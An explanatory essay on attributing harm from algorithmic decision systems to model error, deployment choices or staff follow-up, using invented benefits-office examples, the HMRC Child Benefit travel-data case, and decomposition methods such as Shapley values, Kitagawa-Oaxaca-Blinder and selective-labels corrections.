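# Separating Model Error from Choices About Where AI Is Used

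## What are the three sources of harm in an AI deployment?

Government agencies, banks, hospitals and police forces use statistical models to help decide whom to check, whom to refuse and whom to help first. Such a model takes the records an organisation holds about a person and returns a score, usually an estimate of how likely something is, such as a borrower defaulting or a benefit claim being wrong. A deployment is the model in use, with the rules, staff and procedures around it. When a deployment leaves people worse off, the cause may be the score itself, the organisation's choice of what to score and whom, or what staff did after seeing the score. To stop the harm, an auditor has to find out which. The kind of model matters less than one might expect, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) presents one framework intended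 to cover both classical machine learning and generative AI.

### From purpose to result

A hypothetical benefits office pays a housing allowance to 1,000 households. The stated purpose of its AI deployment, meaning the result the operator says it should achieve, is to reduce the money lost to fraud. The office's files don't reliably record who committed fraud, but they do record whether staff reduced or stopped a payment after reviewing a claim. The data team therefore uses that as the predicted outcome, the quantity the model learns to estimate.

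The next step is case selection, the choice of which households to score or act on. This office scores all 1,000, though it could have left out pensioners or anyone reviewed in the past year. The model takes each household's records and returns a probability between 0 and 1, and the office lists every household above its cut-off of 0.2. In the human follow-up, a caseworker telephones the household, asks for bank statements, suspends the payment or does nothing. There is no result to compare with the stated purpose until this follow-up ends.

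Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write the middle of this chain in symbols. Let X be a household's records and Y the predicted outcome. The score is R(X) = E[Y | X], the average of Y among households with those records, which is a probability when the outcome is yes-or-no. The assessment Ŷ is 1 if R(X) > t and 0 otherwise, where t is the cut-off. The caseworker then makes a decision, D, which is what affects the household. Raji and colleagues criticise typical accounts of these systems for covering only X, R and Y, although the organisation also decides which cases the model is used on and which actions staff may take. They argue that better accuracy alone rarely leads straightforwardly to better outcomes.

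### Where the harm comes in

Model error is the gap between a model's predictions and the true values of the outcome it predicts. One of the office's claimants is a cleaner whose hours change every month. Her claim is correct, but her bank records resemble those of people who under-report their earnings. The model scores her at 0.45, and she loses two weeks collecting payslips.

Deployment choices are the operator's decisions about which outcome to predict, how to select cases and where to set the cut-off. A second household has been overpaid for four months because the office entered the wrong rent. The model correctly predicts that a review would lower the payment, and a more accurate model would have put the family on the same list. But the office has labelled that list "fraud risk", so the family has to attend a fraud interview over the office's mistake.

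With a third household the score is fair and the office's guidance asks for a telephone call. The caseworker, who is behind on her list, suspends the payment first and calls five weeks later, by which time the rent is overdue. Human follow-up covers inaction too. If a correctly flagged overpayment runs on for nine months while the file waits, the household ends up owing nine months' money instead of one. (The boundaries can blur, since managers' rules shape what caseworkers do.)

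Official assurances often cover only one part of an AI deployment. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, and that the department says staff will make all decisions. A month earlier, the department had told a member of parliament that it does not use AI to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not be a fraud investigation. Neither shows how well the model selects claims. A claimant is reviewed because of the model's score and the cut-off, whoever makes the final decision.

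### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Suppose 50 of the office's 1,000 households receive too much money. With the cut-off at 0.2, the model flags 135 households, of which 40 receive too much and 95 receive the right amount. Those 95 are false positives. The 10 overpaid households that the model does not flag are false negatives.

The model catches 80% of the overpayments and wrongly flags only 10% of everyone else, but seven in ten households on the list have nothing wrong with their claim. This happens because the base rate, the share of all households for which the predicted outcome is true, is only 5%. Out of 1,000 households, the model flags 40 of the 50 that were overpaid and 95 of the 950 that were paid correctly.

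Real base rates vary widely between benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts the share of overpaid claims at 21 in 100 for Universal Credit (the main payment for people on low incomes or out of work), 3 in 100 for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit), and 2 in 100 for the State Pension. Here is what the invented model would do with 1,000 claims of each kind if its error rates stayed the same, though a real model's probably would not.

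| Benefit | Overpaid claims | Rightly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | 210 | 168 | 42 | 79 | 68% |
| Personal Independence Payment | 30 | 24 | 6 | 97 | 20% |
| State Pension | 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |

If an operator moved this model from Universal Credit to pensions without changing its code, most of its flags would become false, even though its error rates stayed the same. The operator's choice of cases would have caused the change.

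It is easy to use the wrong base rate. The 2.2% benefit fraud rate in the Department for Work and Pensions' answer to parliament is a share of spending, not of claims. In Universal Credit, overpayments make up 8.5% of spending and affect 21% of claims. The figures come from specialists' checks on a representative sample, and the department's *Background information and methodology note* warns that they do not measure proven fraud.

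Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the invented office raises it from 0.2 to 0.3, the list shrinks to 60 households, 24 of them overpaid. False positives fall from 95 to 36 and false negatives rise from 10 to 26, although the model and its scores stay the same. Sometimes the budget determines the cut-off, for example when the office has staff for only 60 reviews. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) still calls the choice ethical, because whoever sets the cut-off accepts a certain risk of being wrong about people.

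A decision can be wrong about the person, or wrong given what the records show. Suppose ten households have identical records and three of them were overpaid. A score of 0.3 is exactly right for the group, but with the cut-off at 0.2, all ten go on the list, seven of them wrongly. Those seven count as model error because the prediction missed the true value. Retraining on the same records won't help them; they need better records or a different cut-off.

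### Accurate about what?

All of these counts compare the model's predictions with the outcome it is meant to predict. Ideally they would compare the predictions with the right decision in each case, but *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers who knew the right decision would not need a proxy for it. A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. For example, arrests are used as a proxy for crimes, and reduced payments as a proxy for fraud.

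In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) split model-building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose a recorded quantity, Y, to stand in for what they care about, Y*. In the prediction step, they train a model to estimate Y. Developers can check the prediction step by testing the model on held-out data. They cannot check the measurement step this way because nobody recorded Y*, and a model that estimates Y well may still estimate Y* poorly.

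In the benefits office example, suppose that of the 50 overpaid households, 20 committed fraud, 10 made an honest mistake, and 20 were overpaid because of the office's own mistakes. An oracle, an imaginary model that predicts the outcome perfectly, would flag exactly these 50 households, with no false positives or false negatives, even though 30 of them committed no fraud. A household whose fraud no reviewer would ever spot counts as correctly paid, so the oracle would not flag it.

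How much this matters depends on the benefit. The department classes an overpayment as fraud only where there is evidence or suspicion of intent, and it counts claimants' mistakes and official mistakes separately. In Universal Credit, fraud made up about four-fifths of the money overpaid, so overpayment is a tolerable proxy for fraud there, at least by value. In the State Pension, fraud rounded to zero, while claimants' mistakes accounted for £170 million and official mistakes for £60 million. A model could therefore predict State Pension overpayments very accurately and find almost no fraud.

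*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) raises the same worry about child welfare, where critics ask whether screening models simply flag the families who deal with social services most. The paper argues that a standard evaluation can miss this flaw because it tests the model against the faulty proxy.

### Different repairs, different hands

If the cleaner's score was wrong, the data team can retrain the model or give it better records. If the office bought the model, as many public bodies do, it may have to ask the vendor to do this. Retraining would not help the family with the mistyped rent, because a model that got better at predicting reduced payments would find more of the office's own mistakes, and more such families would be called to interview. Someone senior has to change what the model predicts or what the list is used for. The caseworker's manager has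 to deal with the late telephone call.

A recent British case shows the same division in practice. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit, which people generally lose the right to when they move abroad. In August 2025 HMRC began opening enquiries into claimants whose travel records suggested they had left. It used data matching rather than a trained model, so the match served as the prediction. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened.

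The travel records showed planned journeys, including ones people later cancelled. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border from Ireland looked as if they had never returned. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full rollout, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning, and the scheme saved £60 million.

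When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it had changed every part of the process. It improved the match by adding Home Office data on sea and rail crossings to the flight data. It changed case selection by leaving out Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland and putting a payroll check back at the start. It also changed follow-up by giving people a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. The government board that had approved the data sharing could not have changed the letters or suspensions, because its remit does not cover how a department runs its enquiries. HMRC's own staff had agreed at a workshop to move the payroll check, and no single senior official was responsible for the whole process.

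### Worse off than what?

Harm means being worse off than under some alternative. In the most widely accepted version, given in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This definition doesn't specify what would have happened instead.

If the invented office would otherwise review nobody, its model subjects 95 correctly paid households to a needless review. But an organisation would seldom do nothing without a model, and Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what it would do. Suppose the office would otherwise review 135 households drawn at random, which is the same amount of work. About 128 of them would be correctly paid, and staff would find about 7 overpayments instead of 40. Compared with that, the model spares about 33 correctly paid households a needless review.

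*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital whose image-reading system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. The patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened under a human reader, who would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are a fair comparison. Beckers and colleagues define harm as an outcome worse than a default, and they consider it a merit of this definition that people can disagree openly about what the default should be.

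Totals can also hide harm to individuals. A random draw would have selected only about 13 of the 95 households the model wrongly flags, so the other 82 are worse off with the model, while about 115 households that the draw would have selected are better off. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) distinguishes counterfactual harm, where anyone fares worse than under the existing practice, from interventionist harm, where average welfare falls. The paper favours averages because counting winners and losers between pairs of policies can produce a circular ranking. In its invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment and weak antibiotics at least as well as strong ones, yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. Average welfare is the same in all three cases. This is a fair argument for ranking policies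 by averages, but the 82 households are still worse off with the model.

A disparity, as distinct from a harm, is a difference between groups in how often they are selected, refused, wrongly flagged or harmed. Suppose the office's model flags 45 of 250 lone parents (18%) and 90 of 750 other households (12%). If the office used to review everybody every year, there is a disparity even though no household faces more reviews than before. The office could also cause harm without a disparity by suspending payments without cause at the same rate in both groups.

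Tests of Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation, produced the second kind of finding. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city revised the model after tests showed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city scrapped the model. The city had also promised in its public register to determine whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. That requires a comparison with the old way of working, which measuring a gap between men and women does not provide.

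HMRC compared its scheme with the alternative of making all claimants reconfirm their eligibility periodically. Its early assessment judged the burden on wrongly selected claimants to be small, and preferable to that alternative. The National Audit Office concluded that the rollout had suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to, which makes sense only if the rollout is compared with a better-run version of the same scheme. Even with such a comparison, the cause can be hard to identify. HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot as ineligible, and 38% in the rollout. It attributes the drop to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone. But the payroll check had also moved, and the matching had come to cover five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. Working out how much each change contributed would require knowing what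 the rollout would have found with only that change made.

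## How can a harm be divided among its sources?

Splitting HMRC's drop among its possible causes would be a decomposition, which divides a total harm or disparity into parts and assigns each part to a source. The arithmetic is easy, but there is usually more than one correct way to divide the total, and the answers can differ widely.

An auditor can write the amount of harm as a function, H(c, m, f), of the deployment choices c, the model m and the human follow-up f. The auditor then picks a reference state to compare with the real one, and replaces one argument at a time with its reference value.

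### One change at a time

Suppose a benefits agency pilots a fraud model in one region before using it nationally, and the harm is the number of innocent households whose payments staff suspend. In the pilot, the agency scores 10,000 innocent households, the model flags 2% of them, and staff suspend payments to 10% of those flagged, which makes 20 wrongful suspensions. In the national rollout, the agency scores 30,000 innocent households, the model flags 4% of them, and staff suspend payments to 50% of those flagged, which makes 600. With the pilot as the reference, there are 580 extra suspensions to explain.

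One way to divide the increase is to start from the pilot and change one factor at a time. If the agency had scored 30,000 households with everything else as in the pilot, staff would have wrongly suspended 60, 40 more than in the pilot. The rollout's false-flag rate alone would have added 20, and the rollout's staff practice alone would have added 80. These three separate effects total 140, about a quarter of the increase.

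Another method is to start from the rollout and undo each change separately. Going back to 10,000 households removes 400 suspensions, going back to 2% false flags removes 300, and going back to the pilot's staff practice removes 480. These reductions add up to 1,180, about twice the increase.

The factors interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the state of the others. Tripling the number of households adds 40 suspensions when there were 20 before, and 400 when there were 200. Made separately, the three changes add 140 suspensions in total. A larger caseload and a worse false-flag rate together add 40 more than the two do separately, a larger caseload and hastier staff add 160 more, and a worse false-flag rate and hastier staff add 80 more. Another 160 appear only when all three change. So 440 of the 580 added suspensions can't be attributed to any single factor.

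For someone who can repair only one thing this month, the second set of numbers is the useful one, and it favours the staff. But the repairs overlap. Once staff are back to suspending 10%, only 120 wrongful suspensions remain, and cutting the caseload to 10,000 then removes 80 of them, where it would have removed 400 before. (The extreme case is a single accident with several necessary causes, where repairing any one of them prevents all of the harm.)

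One way to make the parts add up is to move from the pilot to the rollout one factor at a time, crediting each factor with the rise in harm at its step. The factors can be changed in six possible orders.

| Order of the changes | Case selection | Model | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case selection, model, staff | 40 | 60 | 480 |
| Case selection, staff, model | 40 | 300 | 240 |
| Model, case selection, staff | 80 | 20 | 480 |
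| Model, staff, case selection | 400 | 20 | 160 |
| Staff, case selection, model | 200 | 300 | 80 |
| Staff, model, case selection | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| Average | about 193 | about 133 | about 253 |

The shares add up to 580 in each order, but most of them change with the order. The model accounts for 20 suspensions if it is put first and 300 if it is put last, so a vendor could choose the first order to minimize its responsibility, and a manager could choose the second to blame the vendor for more. Order also matters in the published figures on tax audits.

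### Averaging over the orders

The averages in the bottom row are Shapley values. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way of sharing out what a group of players earns together, and Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, adapted it to the study of inequality. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, give the general formula. In the notation used here, the contribution of factor j out of n factors is

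C(j) = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [H(s and j changed) − H(only s changed)]

The sum runs over every set s of the other factors, and k is the number of factors in s. With three factors, the weights are 1/3 for changing j first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where one other factor has already changed, and 1/3 for changing j last. For case selection, the weighted sum is 40/3 + 80/6 + 200/6 + 400/3, or about 193.

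Audoly and colleagues list four properties that only this method has in combination: the contributions add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, a factor that never affects the result gets zero, and the method is linear. Linearity means that an auditor who divides the harm in each of two regions and adds the parts gets the same answer as one who divides the combined harm. Anyone who accepts these four conditions must also accept the averages, which settles the dispute between the vendor and the manager over who goes first.

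Averaging divides the harm by splitting every interaction equally. Of the 160 suspensions that occur only when the larger caseload and the hastier staff are combined, it assigns 80 to each. Nothing in the agency's data supports an equal split. If senior managers tripled the caseload knowing that staff were already suspending half of the innocent households on the list, one could reasonably hold the managers responsible for all 160. Averaging replaces that judgement about responsibility with a convention.

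The choice of reference matters even more. Suppose the auditor compares the rollout's model with an oracle instead of the pilot's model and keeps the other two reference values the same. Suppose also that the predicted outcome is fraud itself, so the oracle flags no innocent household. There are now 600 suspensions to explain. The model's share doubles from 133 to about 267, while case selection falls to about 147 and staff to about 187. The model goes from the smallest source to the largest, even though the rollout is the same.

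The shares also depend on how the auditor groups the factors. If the auditor counts case selection and the model as one factor because one department runs both, the staff's share rises from 253 to 280.

The calculation also has a practical problem, because with three factors it needs eight values of H and the agency has observed only two. In this example the other six come from multiplication, which assumes that staff who suspended 10% of a list of 200 innocent households would also suspend 10% of a list of 1,200. If an auditor prints all eight values next to the averages, readers can at least see which are estimates.

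### Group mix and rates within groups

The example attributes the rise in false flags from 2% to 4% to the model, but an unaltered model can also flag more innocent people if the agency starts scoring a different mix of people. Demographers have long had a method for this kind of problem. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a way to calculate how much of the difference between two death rates comes from the populations' ages and how much comes from different death rates at the same age.

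Let p be the share of a group that falls in category k, and r the rate of the outcome within that category. For groups A and B, Kitagawa's formula is

rate in A − rate in B = Σ (p_A − p_B) × (r_A + r_B)/2 + Σ (r_A − r_B) × (p_A + p_B)/2

where both sums run over the categories. The first sum is the part due to group mix and the second is the part due to rates within the categories.

The invented benefits office flagged 18% of lone parents and 12% of other households. Suppose that 60% of the lone parents have irregular earnings, against 20% of the others. Among households with irregular earnings, the model flags 24% of lone parents and 20% of the rest. Among those with steady earnings, it flags 9% of lone parents and 10% of the rest. Group mix accounts for 5 percentage points of the 6-point gap (0.4 × 22% − 0.4 × 9.5%). Differences in flag rates within the earnings categories account for the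 remaining point (0.4 × 4% − 0.6 × 1%). So most of the gap exists because lone parents more often have irregular earnings, and the model flags households with irregular earnings more often.

Averaging the two groups is also a choice, and with two factors it is the Shapley average. If the auditor uses the other households' flag rates as the standard for both groups, group mix accounts for 4 points and rates for 2. If the auditor uses the lone parents' flag rates instead, group mix accounts for all 6. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports the interaction separately. Here it would assign 4 points to mix, none to rates and 2 to the interaction.

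In 1973 two economists, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, independently published a version that uses regression, so that it can handle characteristics such as years of experience that don't come in categories. They applied it to wages. With B as the reference group, it is

average in A − average in B = (X_A − X_B) × β_B + X_A × (β_A − β_B)

where X is a group's average characteristics and β is the set of regression coefficients linking those characteristics to the outcome. Economists call the first term "explained" and the second "unexplained". Many papers now use the joint name Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, object that the methods coincide only when the outcome is yes-or-no, every characteristic is a category, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. They also point out that Kitagawa's version needs only the proportions and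 rates. This would suit an outside auditor, to whom an agency may give a table of percentages but not people's files.

*Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the "unexplained" part contains the contribution of unobserved factors as well as any discrimination. For example, if the lone parents' earnings are more irregular than those of other households in the same category, the effect will appear as a difference in rates. Opacic, in *Disparity Analysis*, classes the method as descriptive, in contrast to approaches that estimate how a disparity would change if someone intervened. The 5 points for group mix therefore do not predict what would happen if the office helped lone parents find steadier work.

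The choice of reference group can change the sign of a factor's contribution to a gap, as well as its size. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compares deaths among male and female intensive-care patients. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, the in-hospital death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, the men's condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap, which suggests that the men arrived sicker. With men as the reference, it accounted for −0.7 points, which suggests that the men arrived slightly healthier, if anything. The results differ because some of the coefficients have opposite signs for men and women. Mortality rose with heart rate in one sex and fell with it in the other.

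This reversal is weak, because neither the total gap in this subset nor the −0.7 was statistically distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues ran the same comparison on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets, but the reversal was significant at the 5% level in only 2. With TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables of data, prediction was better, but there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. Reversals were rare in US Census data, so how often they occur depends on the data. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the results with both reference groups. They advise against relying on the Shapley average here, because averaging a positive and a negative number hides the difference in sign.

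### When a model does worse on new people

Machine-learning researchers use the same split to explain why a model that worked in one place fails in another. Let L₀(x) be the model's average error for people with records x in the old population, and L₁(x) its average error for people with the same records in the new one. Then

increase in error = [average of L₀ over the new people − average of L₀ over the old people] + average of (L₁ − L₀) over the new people

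The first part comes from scoring different people, including some the model always scored less accurately. The second comes from a change in how records relate to outcomes, so people with the same records as before now have different outcomes.

In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), Singh, Xia and colleagues divided a drop in accuracy among its sources. They trained a model on general patients at a public hospital in San Francisco to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, then applied it to patients with heart failure. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mostly because the two groups of patients had different characteristics. Two groups of diagnoses, both connected with drug use or mental health, contributed most. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current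 or past substance use.

The performance of a second model, which predicts whether someone has public health insurance, fell from 84% to 66% when the researchers moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana. Here the main cause was that the relation between records and outcomes changed, especially for income. People with a given income may be likely to have public insurance in one state but not in the other, perhaps because living costs differ.

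The two results call for different repairs. In an earlier version of the paper, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain that when the change in who is scored causes most of the drop in performance, developers typically retrain the model on the original data, giving more weight to cases that resemble the new population. Otherwise, they usually need to collect new data. Attributing a large part of the drop to the change in population doesn't absolve the developer. Using a general model on heart-failure patients is case selection, which might make the hospital responsible for the first drop, but a model trained on more such patients might have performed well on them.

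The method needs recorded outcomes from the new population. It also needs similar cases in both populations, because nobody can estimate the old error rate for a kind of patient the old hospital never saw. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses this second problem by adding a third part for cases that were rare or absent in training. Order also matters here. The formula above changes the population first and the relation second, and the reverse order would generally give different numbers.

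An average can also hide a much larger loss in one group of patients. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), Singh, Xia and colleagues moved another readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up two-fifths of the new patients. The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits, both as a difference between the patients and as a change in how records relate to outcomes. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted emergency visits from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer found a subgroup that the change in population had significantly harmed, which suggests that the apparent difference between the patients was partly a difference in record-keeping.

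*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this confusion. One of its cases is a model that predicts which subscribers to a music-streaming service will fail to renew. A drop in recorded listening can look the same whether people are listening less or a fault has stopped the system from matching some users to their listening history and filled the gap with zeros. If people are listening less, more of them will leave, but if the fault caused the drop, their behaviour hasn't changed.

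Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without using the new outcomes. A standard method that assumes the population has changed was off by 0.01 when that was true and by 0.16 when the cause was a recording fault. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 when there was one and by 0.41 when behaviour had changed. When both happened, the two methods were off by 0.11 and 0.36, while assuming that nothing had changed was off by only 0.06.

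Their own approach reproduces each change separately on older data with known outcomes, and it generally gave better estimates. It also calculates what they call repair gain, which is the improvement from fixing one fault while the population and all other faults stay as they are now. The comparison of 400, 300 and 480 in the benefits agency example is of the same kind. The main tests assumed that engineers had already identified each fault, which may be the hardest part in a real system.

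### What the cut-off adds

A disparity in decisions may come from the outcomes being predicted, from the prediction itself, or from the cut-off that turns the prediction into a decision. Plecko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows how much the cut-off can add, using a hypothetical company that automates its hiring. In the past, the company hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that uses only an applicant's sex, and predicts as well as possible from that, gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company hires all of the men and none of the women.

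Plecko and Bareinboim measure the effect of the cut-off by subtracting each person's score from the resulting decision, which counts as 1 or 0. This gives 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for a man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for a woman, a difference of 98 points. So 2 points of the 100-point disparity in hiring come from the past outcomes, 98 come from the cut-off, and none come from the prediction.

Real data contain more than one characteristic, so the method also separates the routes by which a disparity arises. Race might affect a prediction directly or through something it influences, such as a criminal record. Race and the prediction might also be associated because of background differences such as age. The method then divides the disparity from each route into an inherited part and a part that the cut-off adds.

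Plecko and Bareinboim applied this to data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on recorded reoffending but did have one on the tool's predictions, so the predictions added a disparity along that route. The 50% risk cut-off had a marked effect along all three routes.

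These conclusions depend on the auditor's assumed causal diagram, in which no unrecorded factor affects both race and the outcome or otherwise distorts the comparisons. In the hiring example, the past outcomes were people's decisions, and if those people discriminated, the 2 "inherited" points are discrimination too. Where the recorded outcome is an arrest, the inherited part includes police decisions about whom to arrest. The method also treats the decision as following automatically from the cut-off. To include f, an auditor would need a record of what the judge or caseworker did with each score.

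The split may have a legal use. US discrimination law sometimes allows an employer to use a factor that disadvantages one group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that regulators should decide separately whether a cut-off may widen a difference that already exists. Under their stricter rule, even if a court accepted the 2-point difference in the hiring scores, the company could not use a cut-off that turned that difference into a workforce with no women.

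## What can be measured when outcomes are known only for selected cases?

To divide a harm among its sources, an auditor needs to know what happened to people, and that information is often missing. For example, a judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will come back to court. The court can check that prediction only if she releases him, since a detained defendant has no opportunity to miss his court date. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because outcomes, or "labels", are known only for the cases that someone's decision selected.

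Suppose a court hears 1,000 bail cases. The judges release 700 defendants, of whom 140 fail to appear. A model whose ratings the judges didn't see rates 250 of the 1,000 as high-risk. The judges released 100 of those 250, and 40 of the 100 failed to appear, so among released defendants a high-risk rating was right 40% of the time. The other 150 were in jail, so we don't know whether they would have come to court. The rating was right for 40 of the 250 (16%) if all of them would have, and for 190 (76%) if none would. The judges' mistakes can't be fully counted either, because 140 releases went wrong but the number of needless detentions could be anything from 0 to 300.

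Training a model on such data causes another problem. Suppose the judges release defendants with long criminal records only when a parent comes to court and promises to bring them back, but the data don't show whether a parent came. The model learns that defendants with long records usually return, so it also recommends releasing those whose parents didn't come.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of case and all those cases turn out the same way, so the new outcomes contain no information about the cases it rejects. Learning only from accepted cases can leave such a model arbitrarily far from the right one. Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If doctors order the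 definitive test for only some patients, those patients' results can give a wrong estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy.

### Why recorded outcomes mislead

Missing outcomes are one of several reasons an auditor can't take the records at face value. Guerdan and colleagues drew a causal diagram of how the records come about. A person's recorded characteristics, X, and whatever else the decision-maker noticed, Z, both influence the decision, D. The decision can then affect both the outcome people care about, Y*, and its recorded proxy, Y.

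Measurement error, the gap between Y and Y*, can arise even when the decision does not affect the outcome, for example when a model estimates the nutritional content of food. The other problems arise only when the decision affects the outcome.

An intervention effect occurs when the decision changes the outcome. Suppose a school tutors pupils who would otherwise have a 60% chance of failing, and tutoring cuts their failure rate to 20%, which is the rate the school records. A model trained on these records rates similar pupils as low-risk, and if the school uses the model to allocate tutoring, it will stop tutoring the pupils who gain most from it. Every pupil here has a recorded outcome, but the school needs to know what the outcome would have been without tutoring.

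With selective labels, the records contain no relevant outcome for some people. For instance, child welfare agencies learn whether a child ends up in foster care only in cases they chose to investigate. Guerdan and colleagues add two complications. Selection bias means past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are over-represented among the known outcomes. Confounding means something outside the records, such as the parent in court, affected both the decision and the outcome.

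An auditor has to tell these problems apart because a remedy for one may not fix another. If a court released everybody for a month, it would have no missing outcomes, but it would still be recording arrests rather than crimes. In a companion paper, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) show that standard corrections for measurement error become unreliable when decisions also affect outcomes, and they develop a method that corrects for both.

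### Weighting and random samples

The easiest remedy for selective labels uses only the existing records. In the court example, the auditor could assume that the 150 high-risk defendants in jail would have behaved like the 100 whom the judges released. Since the judges released two in five of the high-risk group, each released defendant counts for 2.5 people. The 40 who failed to appear then count as 100, and the rating is right for 100 of 250, or 40%. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting.

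The method assumes that the recorded characteristics explain who was released, apart from chance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective labels then become a case of data "missing at random", which statisticians have had methods for handling for decades. The judges must also have released at least some defendants of every kind, or there is nobody to give the extra weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both assumptions to get a single estimate of how an algorithm would perform. When a judge has seen more than the records contain, the paper can offer only a range. I would hesitate to make the first assumption in bail cases, because judges, unlike the model, meet the defendants.

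Reviewing a random sample of the cases that were not selected makes it possible to estimate outcomes for all of them. The invented benefits office flagged 135 of its 1,000 households for review. Of the 865 it left alone, 10 were overpaid, but the office doesn't know that. If it also reviews a random sample of the 865, the share of overpaid households in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all 865, whatever the model or the staff believed about them. Tax authorities audit random returns for the same purpose.

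The drawback is that most of these reviews find nothing. If the office reviews 200 of the unflagged households, it should expect to find two or three overpayments and to bother about 198 households that had none. The sample may also be too small. There is a 7% chance that it contains none of the 10 overpayments, which would make it look as if the model missed nobody. Staff also have to check the random cases as carefully as the flagged ones, which is hard to ensure if they know which is which.

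An auditor with a small budget can choose the extra reviews that would reduce uncertainty most for their cost. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which deals with claims about a model's worst losses, estimates how much uncertainty each new outcome would remove for a given model and cut-off, then divides this by the cost of getting that outcome. The auditor reviews the cases with the highest ratios first.

Choosing cases at random may be acceptable for benefit reviews, where a needless review is only a nuisance, but a court can hardly release people accused of violence at random, and a hospital can't randomly assign treatment for severe brain injury to improve its statistics. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns neurological patients whose treatment makes it impossible to learn whether they could have recovered. The paper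 tests models against recorded outcomes where these exist and against experts' estimates where they don't, so it has to count informed guesses as the truth.

### Lenient and strict judges

The way courts assign judges sometimes creates something close to a natural experiment. In New York City, judges rotate through arraignment shifts, and defendants go before whichever judge is on duty shortly after their arrest. Over many cases, judges who work in the same courtroom at similar times therefore see similar defendants. Some judges release many more defendants than others, so the lenient judges' cases show outcomes for defendants like those whom stricter judges detain.

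Suppose two such judges hear 1,000 cases each. The lenient one releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to appear. The strict one releases 800, of whom 144 fail to appear. An auditor takes the 900 people the lenient judge released and has the model pick the 100 riskiest for detention. This leaves 800 people, the same number as the strict judge released, and the auditor knows whether each of them appeared. If 130 of them failed to appear, the model chose its additional detentions better than the strict judge chose hers.

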